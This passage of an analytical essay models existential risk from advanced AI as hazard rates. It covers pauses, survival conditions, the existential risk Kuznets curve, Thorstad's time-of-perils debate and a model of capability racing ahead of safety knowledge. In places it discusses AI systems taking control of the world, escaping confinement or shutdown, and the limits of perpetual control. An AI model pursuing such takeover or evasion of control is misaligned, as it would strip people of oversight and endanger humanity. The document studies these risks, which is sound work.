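Much of the dispute over the pace of AI is about which row is more accurate. Some safety work, such as passing laws and training new researchers, takes years whatever the latest model can do. Other work needs better AI. McAleese points out that many alignment experiments require actual models, and that the results are more useful if those models resemble the eventual superintelligence. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years ago. Yet Amodei favours a slower pace because it could give that research another year or two. His two positions are compatible if stronger models help but researchers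 still need time to use them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to think that advances in technology lead to greater safety. A richer society loses less by giving up some consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, so a planner will spend more on safety as technology advances. The prospect of faster growth can even make the planner more careful today. On this view, slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly and for a long time. AI policy may well fail in this way. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal, and several competing companies are unlikely to act as a single planner would.

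### What a pause does

During a pause in development, Ḟ is zero, so the formula for H would divide by zero and the pause has to be counted separately. Holding capability at F* for m months adds m × h(F*) of state hazard, if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The pause adds no step hazard, but if developers later resume and reach the same capability, they still take the same steps, so the pause only postpones that hazard. Only a permanent halt avoids it, and even then the state hazard of existing systems continues for as long as people use them.

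Suppose the original 0.2 of state hazard and 0.2 of step hazard are spread evenly over 20 months, so that each adds 0.01 a month. A ten-month pause at the start adds 0.1 of state hazard and raises the total risk from 33 to 39 percent. The pause lowers the total risk only if research done during it cuts the remaining 0.4 of hazard by more than a quarter.

Gan derives a general condition for a short pause to be justified. The hazard still ahead, multiplied by the fraction of it that a month of research removes, must exceed the hazard of operating the current system for that month. At the start of the example, the hazard ahead is 0.4 and a month of operation adds 0.01, so research must remove more than 2.5 percent of the later hazard each month. By month 18 only 0.04 lies ahead, so research must remove more than 25 percent. A late pause is even harder to justify if later models are more dangerous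 to operate, as most people expect. The comparison assumes that development after the pause continues exactly as it would have without it.

The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. In the version that the AI Futures Project lists among its proposals, companies stop improving their frontier models and use all their computing power to serve customers. State hazard then continues, and it could rise if companies run more copies of the model. Gan's model leaves out this effect because its state hazard depends only on capability and safety knowledge. A company that took its most capable model out of service would reduce state hazard as well, but it would lose the revenue from that model.

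A pause also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI that a safe superintelligence would have removed. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent in 2022. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percent a year, so they are barely a reason against delay. Other human-made dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could add much more. By his figures, delay no longer reduces total risk once these other risks together exceed about 1 percent a year. He says his estimate for alignment research is very uncertain, and the threshold depends on it.

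A pause can reduce risk even when research achieves nothing, provided that computing power keeps growing. The lab resumes with more chips, so it passes more quickly through the later levels, where state hazard is highest. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the lab waits but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. Gan's calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If haste is dangerous in itself, catching up could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

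## Whether the risk must eventually fall to zero

A hazard that stays above a fixed positive level for ever makes catastrophe certain, whatever the pace of development. The risk never has to reach zero for long-run survival to be possible, but approaching zero is not always enough. If every single chance of catastrophe is below 1, long-run survival has a positive probability if and only if the cumulative hazard, H, is finite.

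This follows from the survival formula, S = e^(−H). S stays above zero if H is finite and falls toward zero as H grows without limit. A release with risk p adds −ln(1 − p) to H, which is at least p and, for risks below one half, at most 1.4p. H is therefore finite exactly when the ordinary sum of the risks is finite. The proviso about single chances excludes a release that is certain to be fatal, since later safety could not make up for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the condition in continuous time, saying roughly that catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is on track to keep getting safer.

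### Three shrinking risks

Suppose the risk at release n is 1/(n+1), so that the first release carries a risk of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. The chances of getting through are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When we multiply them, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

S(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

The risk per release falls towards zero, and so does the chance of survival.

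Now square each risk, to get 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of getting through release n is 1 − 1/(n+1)², which equals n(n+2)/(n+1)². A similar cancellation gives

S(n) = (n+2)/(2(n+1))

which approaches 1/2. In a third case, the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each release. These risks sum to 20 percent, and the total risk is about 19 percent.

| Risk at release n | Survival after 10 releases | After 100 | After 1,000 | For ever |
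| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(n+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(n+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, a developer at release 1,000 faces a risk of only 0.1 percent from that release, but the chance of reaching release 2,000 without a catastrophe is about a half, and so is the chance of getting from there to release 4,000. In the third row, a developer at release 1,000 has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving all later releases.

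Whether H is finite depends only on the distant future, because any finite number of early releases adds a finite amount to H. Finiteness is therefore a weak condition, and even the earlier example, where H was 10 and there was almost no chance of survival, satisfies it.

### Finite horizons

The cumulative hazard H is finite if the number of exposures is finite and no single exposure is certain to be fatal. It is also finite if only the risk before a fixed date counts. In either case, the hazard doesn't have to fall if it is low enough. Keeping the total risk to 10 percent means keeping H to 0.105, which allows a constant hazard of about 0.1 percent a year over a century, or one in 95,000 a year over ten thousand years.

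Over such horizons, a path that fails the infinite test can be safer than one that passes it. If we divide the 1/(n+1) risks by a thousand, H is still infinite, but the total risk after a million releases is about 1.3 percent. The squared sequence passes the test, yet its first release alone carries a risk of 25 percent.

Surviving forever is an idealisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-caused catastrophes, and they note that a civilization that avoids all of these will eventually be destroyed by a natural one.

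### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The condition doesn't establish whether the hazard will fall fast enough. It might if richer societies spend more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. They call the resulting path, in which the hazard rises and then falls as a society grows richer, the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the Kuznets curves that economists have drawn for inequality and pollution.

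In the model, technology A determines how much society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. A planner chooses the share x that society actually consumes. The rest pays for safety, either through direct spending or because society goes without dangerous products. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast danger grows with technology if nobody takes precautions, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces it. The requirement that β exceed α means that a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. In the authors' simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, but halving x divides it by four, which leaves the same consumption as before and half the hazard.

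The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as a society grows richer. If γ is 2, the utility of consuming C is 1 − 1/C, where zero utility means life is no better than death. Doubling consumption from 2 to 4 raises utility from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it from 100 to 200 raises utility only from 0.99 to 0.995, which is too small a gain to justify much risk. A poor society in the model therefore consumes everything it can, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, society starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls.

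Survival is possible only if γ is above 1. On the planner's best path, the benefit of slightly more consumption balances the harm, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilization's future. The result depends on how that value grows. The figures below use the simulation's other settings, including technology growth of 2 percent a year.

| γ | Value of the future | Hazard in the long run | Long-run survival |
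| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | Levels off | Falls exponentially, by 0.4% a year if γ = 1.5 | Possible |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in a straight line | Falls like 1/t | Impossible |
| Below 1 | Grows exponentially | Settles at a constant, 0.5% a year if γ = 0.5 | Impossible |

When γ is exactly 1, the planner keeps making the world safer and catastrophe is still certain, as with the 1/(n+1) sequence.

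Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. I would not put much weight on the exact value, because such estimates describe people at present incomes and the threshold concerns societies far richer than any that has existed. Even at 1.5, the hazard declines slowly. It peaks about 25 years from now and then takes about 170 years to halve, so about nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak. The decline also depends on growth, and if technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, survival under these settings would require k to be above 5.

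### What could defeat it

The model fails if β is no greater than α, because society could then lower the hazard only by cutting consumption towards zero. To estimate β, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's view that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk over the next decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Spending about 0.06 percent of world consumption would then buy a 5 percent relative cut in risk, which implies a β of at least 87. The baseline risk comes from Toby Ord's educated guesses, and the low cost of the first measures is weak evidence about the cost of safety many generations later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to support the assumption of diminishing returns.

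Under the simulation's settings, a planner who discounts the future ten times as heavily accepts a long-run hazard about six times as high, but the hazard still falls exponentially. On the optimal path, the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes falls towards zero by about 1.2 percent a year, so it is less than a third a century after the hazard peaks. Consumption still grows, but much more slowly than technology. If voters or governments refused ever to give up more than, say, half of potential consumption, the hazard would eventually start rising again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say that their result is not an argument against regulation, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

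Competition is a more immediate problem for AI. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that fear of conquest can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also cites lack of coordination as a possible obstacle to the Kuznets curve. Its numerical analysis instead assumes that the hazard rises with consumption, either in proportion to the logarithm of consumption or towards a fixed ceiling. Under both assumptions, H is infinite if consumption keeps growing.

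The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection to the original model. According to *Summary*, a digest of his work, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but thinks that technology, not consumption, drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology enters the hazard directly, meets this criticism. Even with the original model, Aschenbrenner concluded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

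### Safety without a single failure

Some researchers think no policy could bring the hazard down far enough. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concludes that AI can become safer but never 100 percent safe, and argues that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human existence is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for that would also cover easier cases.

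*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen, explains why such a system might fail eventually. Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps changing itself in response to the world. He suggests that if only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of changes are safe, the machine will eventually follow an unsafe one. Engineers can add mechanisms that correct harmful changes, but he expects the mechanisms to wear down, and like Yampolskiy he compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He also quotes a friend who says that after AGI (artificial general intelligence) people would have to align "AGI+, and AGI++", and so on without end.

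The friend has a point, but Yampolskiy's conclusion by itself is only that the risk stays above zero, which is also true of the two sequences above that allow survival. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would not show that the risk stays above any particular level above zero. His focus on the worst case has the same limitation, because it shows what could go wrong but not how often.

Ellen's "given enough time" needs a further premise too. If a walker starts ten steps from a cliff edge, and each step has a 60 percent chance of being away from the edge and a 40 percent chance of being towards it, the chance of ever going over is (0.4/0.6)^10, or 1.7 percent. The walker never stops taking wrong steps, but the distance from the edge tends to grow. With even odds, the fall is certain. It is also certain at the original odds if a wall stops the walker from getting more than 50 steps away,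 although the fall then takes about nine billion steps on average. The small fraction of safe sequences doesn't show which case applies to AI, because a system with working corrections does not choose its changes at random. That depends on whether the corrections can keep improving faster than new dangers arise. Ellen says that they cannot, citing "complex evolutionary dynamics", but the essay does not derive this.

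In a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, long-run survival is possible even though every safeguard can fail. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and each safeguard has a fixed chance of failing. If that chance is one half, ten independent safeguards let through about one danger in a thousand. Adding one more safeguard with each release would halve the risk each time, as in the sequence that totals 19 percent. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A superintelligent system might defeat them all in the same way, and if the chance of such a shared failure never fell, the risk from each release could not fall below it.

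*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) addresses the erosion of values more directly. Digital error correction could preserve a description of an institution's values for millions of years or longer. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state and let many copies vote on difficult decisions. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of drifting to the wrong answer, independently of the others, a majority of eleven copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting cannot correct an error that all the copies share, however. The argument also assumes that people have already solved alignment, and its strongest claims concern an institution with uncontested power. It gives reason to think that lasting control is possible, but it doesn't show that such control is likely.

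Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. A proof could still establish such a claim. *Limits to Control* (Ellen, last edited July 2025) lists discovering and verifying impossibility theorems among the field's aims. The claim that the hazard has a positive floor is therefore a conjecture for now, as is the opposite claim that it will fall fast enough.

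Even a proven floor on the annual risk would matter only if it were high enough. Ellen accepts that no machine runs forever and says that in practice the danger would extend over hundreds of years. For catastrophe to be more likely than not within 300 years, the hazard would have to average at least 0.23 percent a year, and he does not estimate the rate in his essay.

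## One dangerous transition or a lasting danger

A 20 percent risk of catastrophe by 2100 could come from a few very dangerous years or from a small hazard in every year. If developers build the first AI systems able to take control of the world between 2030 and 2035, and all of the danger falls in those five years, the hazard is about 4.4 percent a year. If the same 20 percent comes from a constant hazard that starts in 2026, the rate is only 0.3 percent a year, but the risk keeps accumulating after 2100. An intermediate case with the same total by 2100 has a 15 percent risk during the transition and about 0.09 percent a year after it.

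| Total risk by | Transition only | Transition, then a low lasting hazard | Constant hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | 20% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2200 | 20% | 27% | 41% |
| 3000 | 20% | 65% | 95% |

How much a temporary effort can achieve also depends on how the hazard is spread over time. If a ten-year safety programme starting in 2026 halves the hazard while it lasts, the total risk by 2100 falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent when all the danger is in the transition, but only to 19 percent when the hazard is constant.

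### The first system able to take control

People who expect a single dangerous transition usually think of AI as a step hazard. In the comments on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post by Thorstad, one reader calls AI a "one-off risk". The reader argues that at some point somebody will create a superhuman AI, which will either wipe out humanity or not. If it does not, a later AI will struggle to do so, because it will face an intelligence that can match it and has a head start.

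How far this concentrates the danger depends on how much protection an aligned system gives. Suppose three developers reach this level one after another, and each of their systems has a 20 percent chance of taking control if nothing opposes it. If aligned systems give no protection, the total risk is 49 percent. If each aligned system helps cut the risk from the next one tenfold, the three risks are 20, 2 and 0.2 percent, and the total is 22 percent.

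But humanity could survive the first such system for reasons that give no protection later. For instance, the developer might have confined it successfully or switched it off in time, and the next developer would then take much the same risk. Another reader of Thorstad's post doubts that even a friendly system would be enough, since it would have to keep to human values for millions of years and coordinate with AIs in space colonies whose values may differ.

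The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk covers only the 18 months of takeoff, so it leaves open whether the danger continues afterward. Suppose takeoff ends in 2030. If the annual risk from then on is 0.1 percent, the total risk by 2100 is 77 percent, and if it is 1 percent, the total is 88 percent. Takeoff accounts for most of the total at either rate, but people who survive it still face a risk over the rest of the century of about 7 percent at the lower rate and 50 percent at the higher one.

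### What would have to be true for the danger to end

Stephen Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, argues that solving alignment is only part of what it takes to end the danger. TAI stands for transformative AI, which he assumes will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He uses "TAI regime" for whatever people, institutions or AI systems control it, and his summary lists four requirements for that regime:

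1. It is exclusive, so that nobody who would cause havoc can join it.
2. It is benevolent, and tries to secure a good future instead of pursuing malicious or short-sighted goals.
3. It is stable, so that it neither degenerates nor falls to a rival.
4. It is successful at alignment, so that its own AI systems do not cause major risks.

Later in the essay he adds resilience, the ability to survive the disasters that happen anyway.

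If the regime isn't exclusive, new developers keep adding to the hazard. Casper points out that different groups released several similar image and video generators between April and November 2022, which suggests that a leader in AI can't expect to go without rivals for long. Some ways of keeping rivals out, such as espionage, are illegal, and antitrust law may forbid others. Better alignment methods don't solve this problem, because a terrorist could use them to align a powerful AI with his goals.

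Casper doubts that extreme power would make anyone more benevolent, noting that fossil fuel companies have profited from activities that endanger the planet. The historical record on stability is also discouraging. His example of the longest-lasting continuous government is the Republic of Venice, which survived for 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time. If a TAI regime lasted 1,100 years on average and were equally likely to fall in any year, the chance of losing it would be about 9 percent per century. Its fall could bring the danger of catastrophe back, though it would not itself be a catastrophe.

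Casper gives no probabilities. If the regime had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of the four requirements, it would have a 41 percent chance of meeting all four. The chance could be higher if meeting one requirement makes meeting the others more likely, as it might if a benevolent regime also invests more in alignment.

A commenter replies to Casper that the problem is not specific to AI. In the commenter's view, solving alignment leaves an unknown amount of time until something else goes wrong, perhaps because AI has given more people access to destructive physical technology. The hazard would then peak several times, with quieter periods in between. The commenter adds that a longer quiet period allows more political change before the next danger.

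### Candidates for a secure state

In a comment on Thorstad's post, Carl Shulman argues that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. He gives reasons to expect such a decline for most of the major dangers.

| Danger | What Shulman expects to remove it |
| --- | --- |
| Natural disasters | Wealth and technology |
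| Biological threats | Cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilisation |
| Nuclear winter | Technology that makes neutral countries immune to its effects |
| Broken supply chains | Local production that can regrow after a disruption |
| Local disasters | Space settlement |
| Misaligned AI | Aligned AI that blocks it |
| Wars with weapons of mass destruction | AI police systems that enforce treaties, possibly for billions of years |

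Shulman also expects the world to move from one situation to another until it reaches a stable one. The danger doesn't have to decline before then. Suppose each century carries a constant 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of entering a secure state, until one of them happens. By the formula for competing hazards, the eventual risk of catastrophe is 5/(5 + 20), or 20 percent.

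Shulman does not derive the predictions on this list from a model. Most of them assume that defence will eventually become easier than attack, which is plausible for natural disasters but much less certain for weapons that people design to get past defences. Stability can also preserve a bad outcome. In the same forum discussion, one reader quotes Holden Karnofsky's view that misaligned AI, among other things, could create a civilization with "locked in" values for billions of years. That would be a catastrophe under the definition used here.

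### Thorstad's challenge to the time of perils

The strongest criticism of the time of perils hypothesis comes from a debate about how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. Thorstad (2022), in the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a simple model from Toby Ord's work. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

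V = v(1 − r)/r

which is v times the expected number of centuries that humanity survives. At a risk of 20 percent per century that number is four, and at 0.1 percent it is 999.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. Its value follows in three steps:

1. The action raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r.
2. Getting through is worth v/r, counting this century and all later ones.
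3. The value of the action is the product of the two, f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent. When risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger but protects a shorter future. Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is high can't easily claim that reducing it has astronomical value, unless they also believe the risk will soon fall.

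He therefore adds a time of perils to the model. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, r_l. The value of the action becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds the value of one century, so any astronomical value must come from the second term, the increased chance of reaching the safe period. With r at 20 percent and f at a tenth, the action has the following values in Thorstad's model, measured in centuries of human life.

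| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it without the action | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The text of the journal version, *High risk, low reward*, gives 160 centuries for a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, but the paper's formula and table give 16. The action has great value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A drop in risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent is a 2,000-fold reduction.

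Thorstad sees no good reason to expect such a drop. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail in their argument. Greater international unity, for example, would make leaders care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. Reducing risk would then matter at most twenty times as much to the leaders of a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and less than seven times as much to those of China or India, which have more than 15 percent each. Even a twentyfold reduction would leave the risk at 1 percent a century, which is far too high for the purpose.

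Thorstad thinks that settling other planets would help mainly with natural disasters. Ord puts natural existential risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would probably be little obstacle to a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth. Thorstad also has doubts about the existential risk Kuznets curve, partly because safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth.

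### Replies that appeal to AI and to uncertainty

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. Thorstad considers the questions this argument raises too difficult to address in the same paper. He therefore concludes that the other arguments fail, which makes the argument from AI all the more important.

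If AI is mainly a step hazard, the dangerous period could be over within a century, in which case N is 1. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the action in the table is worth 200 centuries when this century's risk is 20 percent, and 20 centuries when it is 2 percent. More danger now makes precautions more valuable, the opposite of what Thorstad found when high risk was permanent. One forum reader calculates that this reversal happens whenever N is below 1/r, which means a dangerous period of less than six centuries if r is Ord's one in six. The reply assumes that the later risk will be very low, so it still needs an argument like Shulman's.

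AI may not be the only way to get there. Another reader suggests that people could organise themselves in new ways to build very robust, self-correcting institutions, but considers this far out of reach now.

Shulman's other objection is that averaging the possible later risks before applying the formula undervalues the action. Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries, and the risk afterwards is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a century. The action is worth 1.6 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, an average of 81. Putting the average later risk of about 0.5 percent into the formula gives only 3 centuries. Averaging the risks first gives too little weight to the safer case, where most of the very long futures occur. Shulman cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who reached a similar result for discount rates.

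Thorstad accepts that a small chance of a strong version of the hypothesis could be enough, even one in a million on many assumptions. But he thinks even that chance needs a positive argument. The hypothesis requires risk to rise, then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever, which is an unusual path for any quantity. He also warns that the exact form of the hypothesis matters a lot. If risk falls for a while but flares up from time to time, the future is much shorter than the table suggests.

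In the forum discussion, one reader answers that humanity's survival so far shows that risk used to be low. If it is high now, it may stay high or fall back, and neither would be obviously stranger. Dangers to individuals often fall back. For example, someone who survives a shooting soon has roughly the same chance of dying as before, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of death. Another participant replies that many simple patterns, such as risk levels that change rarely but suddenly, make continued danger more likely. The first reader then concedes that odds of up to about a thousand to one against the hypothesis might be reasonable before any specific evidence, but not 100,000 to one. The second participant doubts that these comparisons are worth much, because they ignore the technology that drives the risk. That seems right, so the dispute depends on what advanced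 AI will do.

Even a low later risk may not amount to a secure state. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, from another forum discussion, objects to a similar model in which the risk never falls below one in 10,000 per period. With such a minimum, catastrophe is eventually certain, but how soon it is likely depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^(−43). If it is a century, which matches Thorstad's lowest figure, the chance is 37 percent.

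### Reading published estimates as hazard profiles

Most published estimates give one probability for one period, which is not enough to show how the risk changes over time. To compare them, we can convert each to a constant rate and ask whether that rate could plausibly last for a century.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Constant yearly risk | Risk over 100 years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
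| Oxford conference, 2008: 19% (median) | Human extinction from any cause | To 2100 | 0.23% | 20% |
| Toby Ord: one in six | Existential catastrophe from any cause | About a century | 0.18% | 17% |
| Evan Hubinger: at least 10% | Human extinction from AI | A decade | 1% | 65% |
| AI Futures Project's example: 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months of takeoff | 60% | Almost 100% |

The conference and Ord estimates are compatible with either a temporary peak in risk or a lasting hazard. A reader of Thorstad's post points out that both estimates are for this century, not every century, and Thorstad concedes that his terminology blurs the difference. Ord probably does not expect the one-in-six risk to recur, since Shulman believes that Ord, like Shulman himself, thinks reaching a robust state is more likely than not.

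Hubinger's figure is more informative when combined with a longer-term estimate. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent over the next decade and 20 percent by 2100 must expect the hazard to fall from about 1 percent a year to an average of 0.2 percent a year after that. The 75 percent example almost has to describe a peak, because at 60 percent a year the chance of surviving a century would be about 10^(−40).

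If a survey asks AI researchers for the chance that AI will ever cause extinction, the question has no end date, so their answers are estimates of the total risk over all time. Any constant hazard above zero would make that total 100 percent, so a researcher who answers 5 percent must expect the danger to fall or end.

Forecasting tournaments can better show whether forecasters expect a brief or lasting danger if they collect forecasts for several dates. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 17 percent by 2100. These figures imply a nearly constant hazard of 0.25 percent a year from 2026. If the 2050 figure is 14 percent instead, the hazard is 0.7 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.07 percent a year after that.

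*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of this kind, though for pandemics rather than AI. It derives the extra yearly death rate during a time of perils from answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The model assumes a constant yearly chance that the present era will end, through the collapse of civilization or a transformation of the economy, most likely by AI. The forecasts therefore help to measure the danger while the era lasts, but they don't show what follows it.

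The timing of a peak in risk depends on what counts as the event. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI takeover could have many steps. An early threshold might be when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, and a late one might be the death of more than a billion people. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the late threshold. If people lost control in 2030 but the deaths came in the 2040s, a forecaster who counted only deaths would date the danger to the 2040s, when it would be too late to act.

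In a 2026 paper, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez tests how much the assumed profile matters over a longer period. He asks how likely civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and compares three hazard structures:

- a time of perils;
- a random process in which the world moves between states and several kinds of risk compete;
- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how capability and governance develop.

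He uses humanity's long survival to set an upper limit on natural risk, then fits the models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median probability of collapse ranges from about 1 percent (an average risk of 0.1 percent a century) in a "post-alignment" case to about 49 percent (6.5 percent a century) in a version of the causal model. This gap is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and he attributes almost all of it to the choice of model structure. Some of it may instead come from the post-alignment case, if that case assumes the most dangerous step has already gone well.

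The tournament forecasts do little to narrow the range. They concern extinction, whereas Sepulveda-Jimenez models collapse, so he needs an extra parameter to connect the two. Fitting the data barely changes his initial assumption about that parameter.

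## Rising capability against accumulated safety knowledge

The danger of a new AI model depends on how much harm it could do without precautions and how much of that danger safety knowledge removes. More capable models are probably more dangerous by default, because they can do more and are harder to contain. Whether risk peaks briefly or persists depends largely on whether safety knowledge grows fast enough to offset the added danger.

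### The break-even rule

A model's *unprotected hazard* is the hazard it would carry without any safety knowledge. If a new generation triples the unprotected hazard and developers learn nothing new, the actual hazard triples too. New knowledge has to remove two thirds of that to restore the old level, and more to make the new generation safer than the last. In general, if the unprotected hazard grows by a factor of g, new knowledge has to remove a share of 1 − 1/g to keep the actual hazard level.

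| Growth in unprotected hazard | Share to remove to hold the hazard steady | Share to remove to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 67% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 3 times | 67% | 83% |
| 10 times | 90% | 95% |

If each of five model generations triples the unprotected hazard, it reaches 243 times its original level, and accumulated safety knowledge must remove 99.6 percent of it to hold the remaining hazard steady. Long-run survival requires more than this, because the remaining hazard must fall.

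### How computing power builds capability and knowledge

Gan describes this contest in continuous time, for a single lab. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The bracketed term is the unprotected hazard, which combines the state and step hazards described earlier. F is capability and Ḟ is its growth rate. S here means safety knowledge, not survival probability. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (ln 2) to S halves the hazard, and adding 1.10 (ln 3) offsets a tripling of the unprotected hazard.

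At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total computing power, K, doubles every six months. If x is the share for capability research, capability grows at the pace

Ḟ = θ × e^(ρF) × √(xK)

where θ is a constant. The square root means that four times the computing power doubles the pace. The factor e^(ρF) represents AI that speeds up AI research. Gan sets ρ so that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Computing power also grows eightfold over 18 months, which multiplies the pace by 2.8. Together, the two effects make capability research 28 times faster.

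Safety knowledge grows at the rate

Ṡ = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

where s is the share of computing power for safety research and σ is the monthly gain at the usual 5 percent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab also learns by studying models already in use. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and devoting everything to safety makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

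In this baseline, better AI accelerates capability research 28-fold but does not speed up safety research, so safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month. That assumption is pessimistic if AI is good at safety research. Gan also considers a version in which a month of safety research yields three times as much knowledge by the end. This raises the final stock of knowledge from 1.55 to 2.13, and the share of the unprotected hazard it removes from 79 to 88 percent. The gain is modest because the lab has its best models for only a short time.

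### Why most of the danger comes in the last months

Gan's formulas give the following path for a lab at full speed.

| Month | Share of the capability range covered | Hazard per month | Total risk so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0047 | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.010 | 4% |
| 12 | 29% | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 49% | 0.10 | 29% |
| 17 | 75% | 0.37 | 52% |
| 18 | 100% | 1.20 | 75% |

Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, and nearly half of it in the last month. The final 1.20 is a monthly rate, which would give a risk of about 70 percent if it lasted a full month.

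Over the 18 months, the unprotected hazard rises from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month, a factor of about 1,200. By the break-even rule, safety knowledge would have to remove 99.9 percent of it to hold the actual hazard steady. It removes 79 percent, so the actual hazard rises about 255-fold.

The danger is concentrated late in the takeoff period largely because better models speed up AI research. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab enters at month 15.1 of 18. If better models did not speed up research, and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months, the lab would enter the upper half after about 11 months, and the same danger would be spread over nearly seven months instead of three. With the speedup, doubling the takeoff period to 36 months would lengthen the time spent in the upper half only from about three months to four.

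### What goes into the model and what comes out

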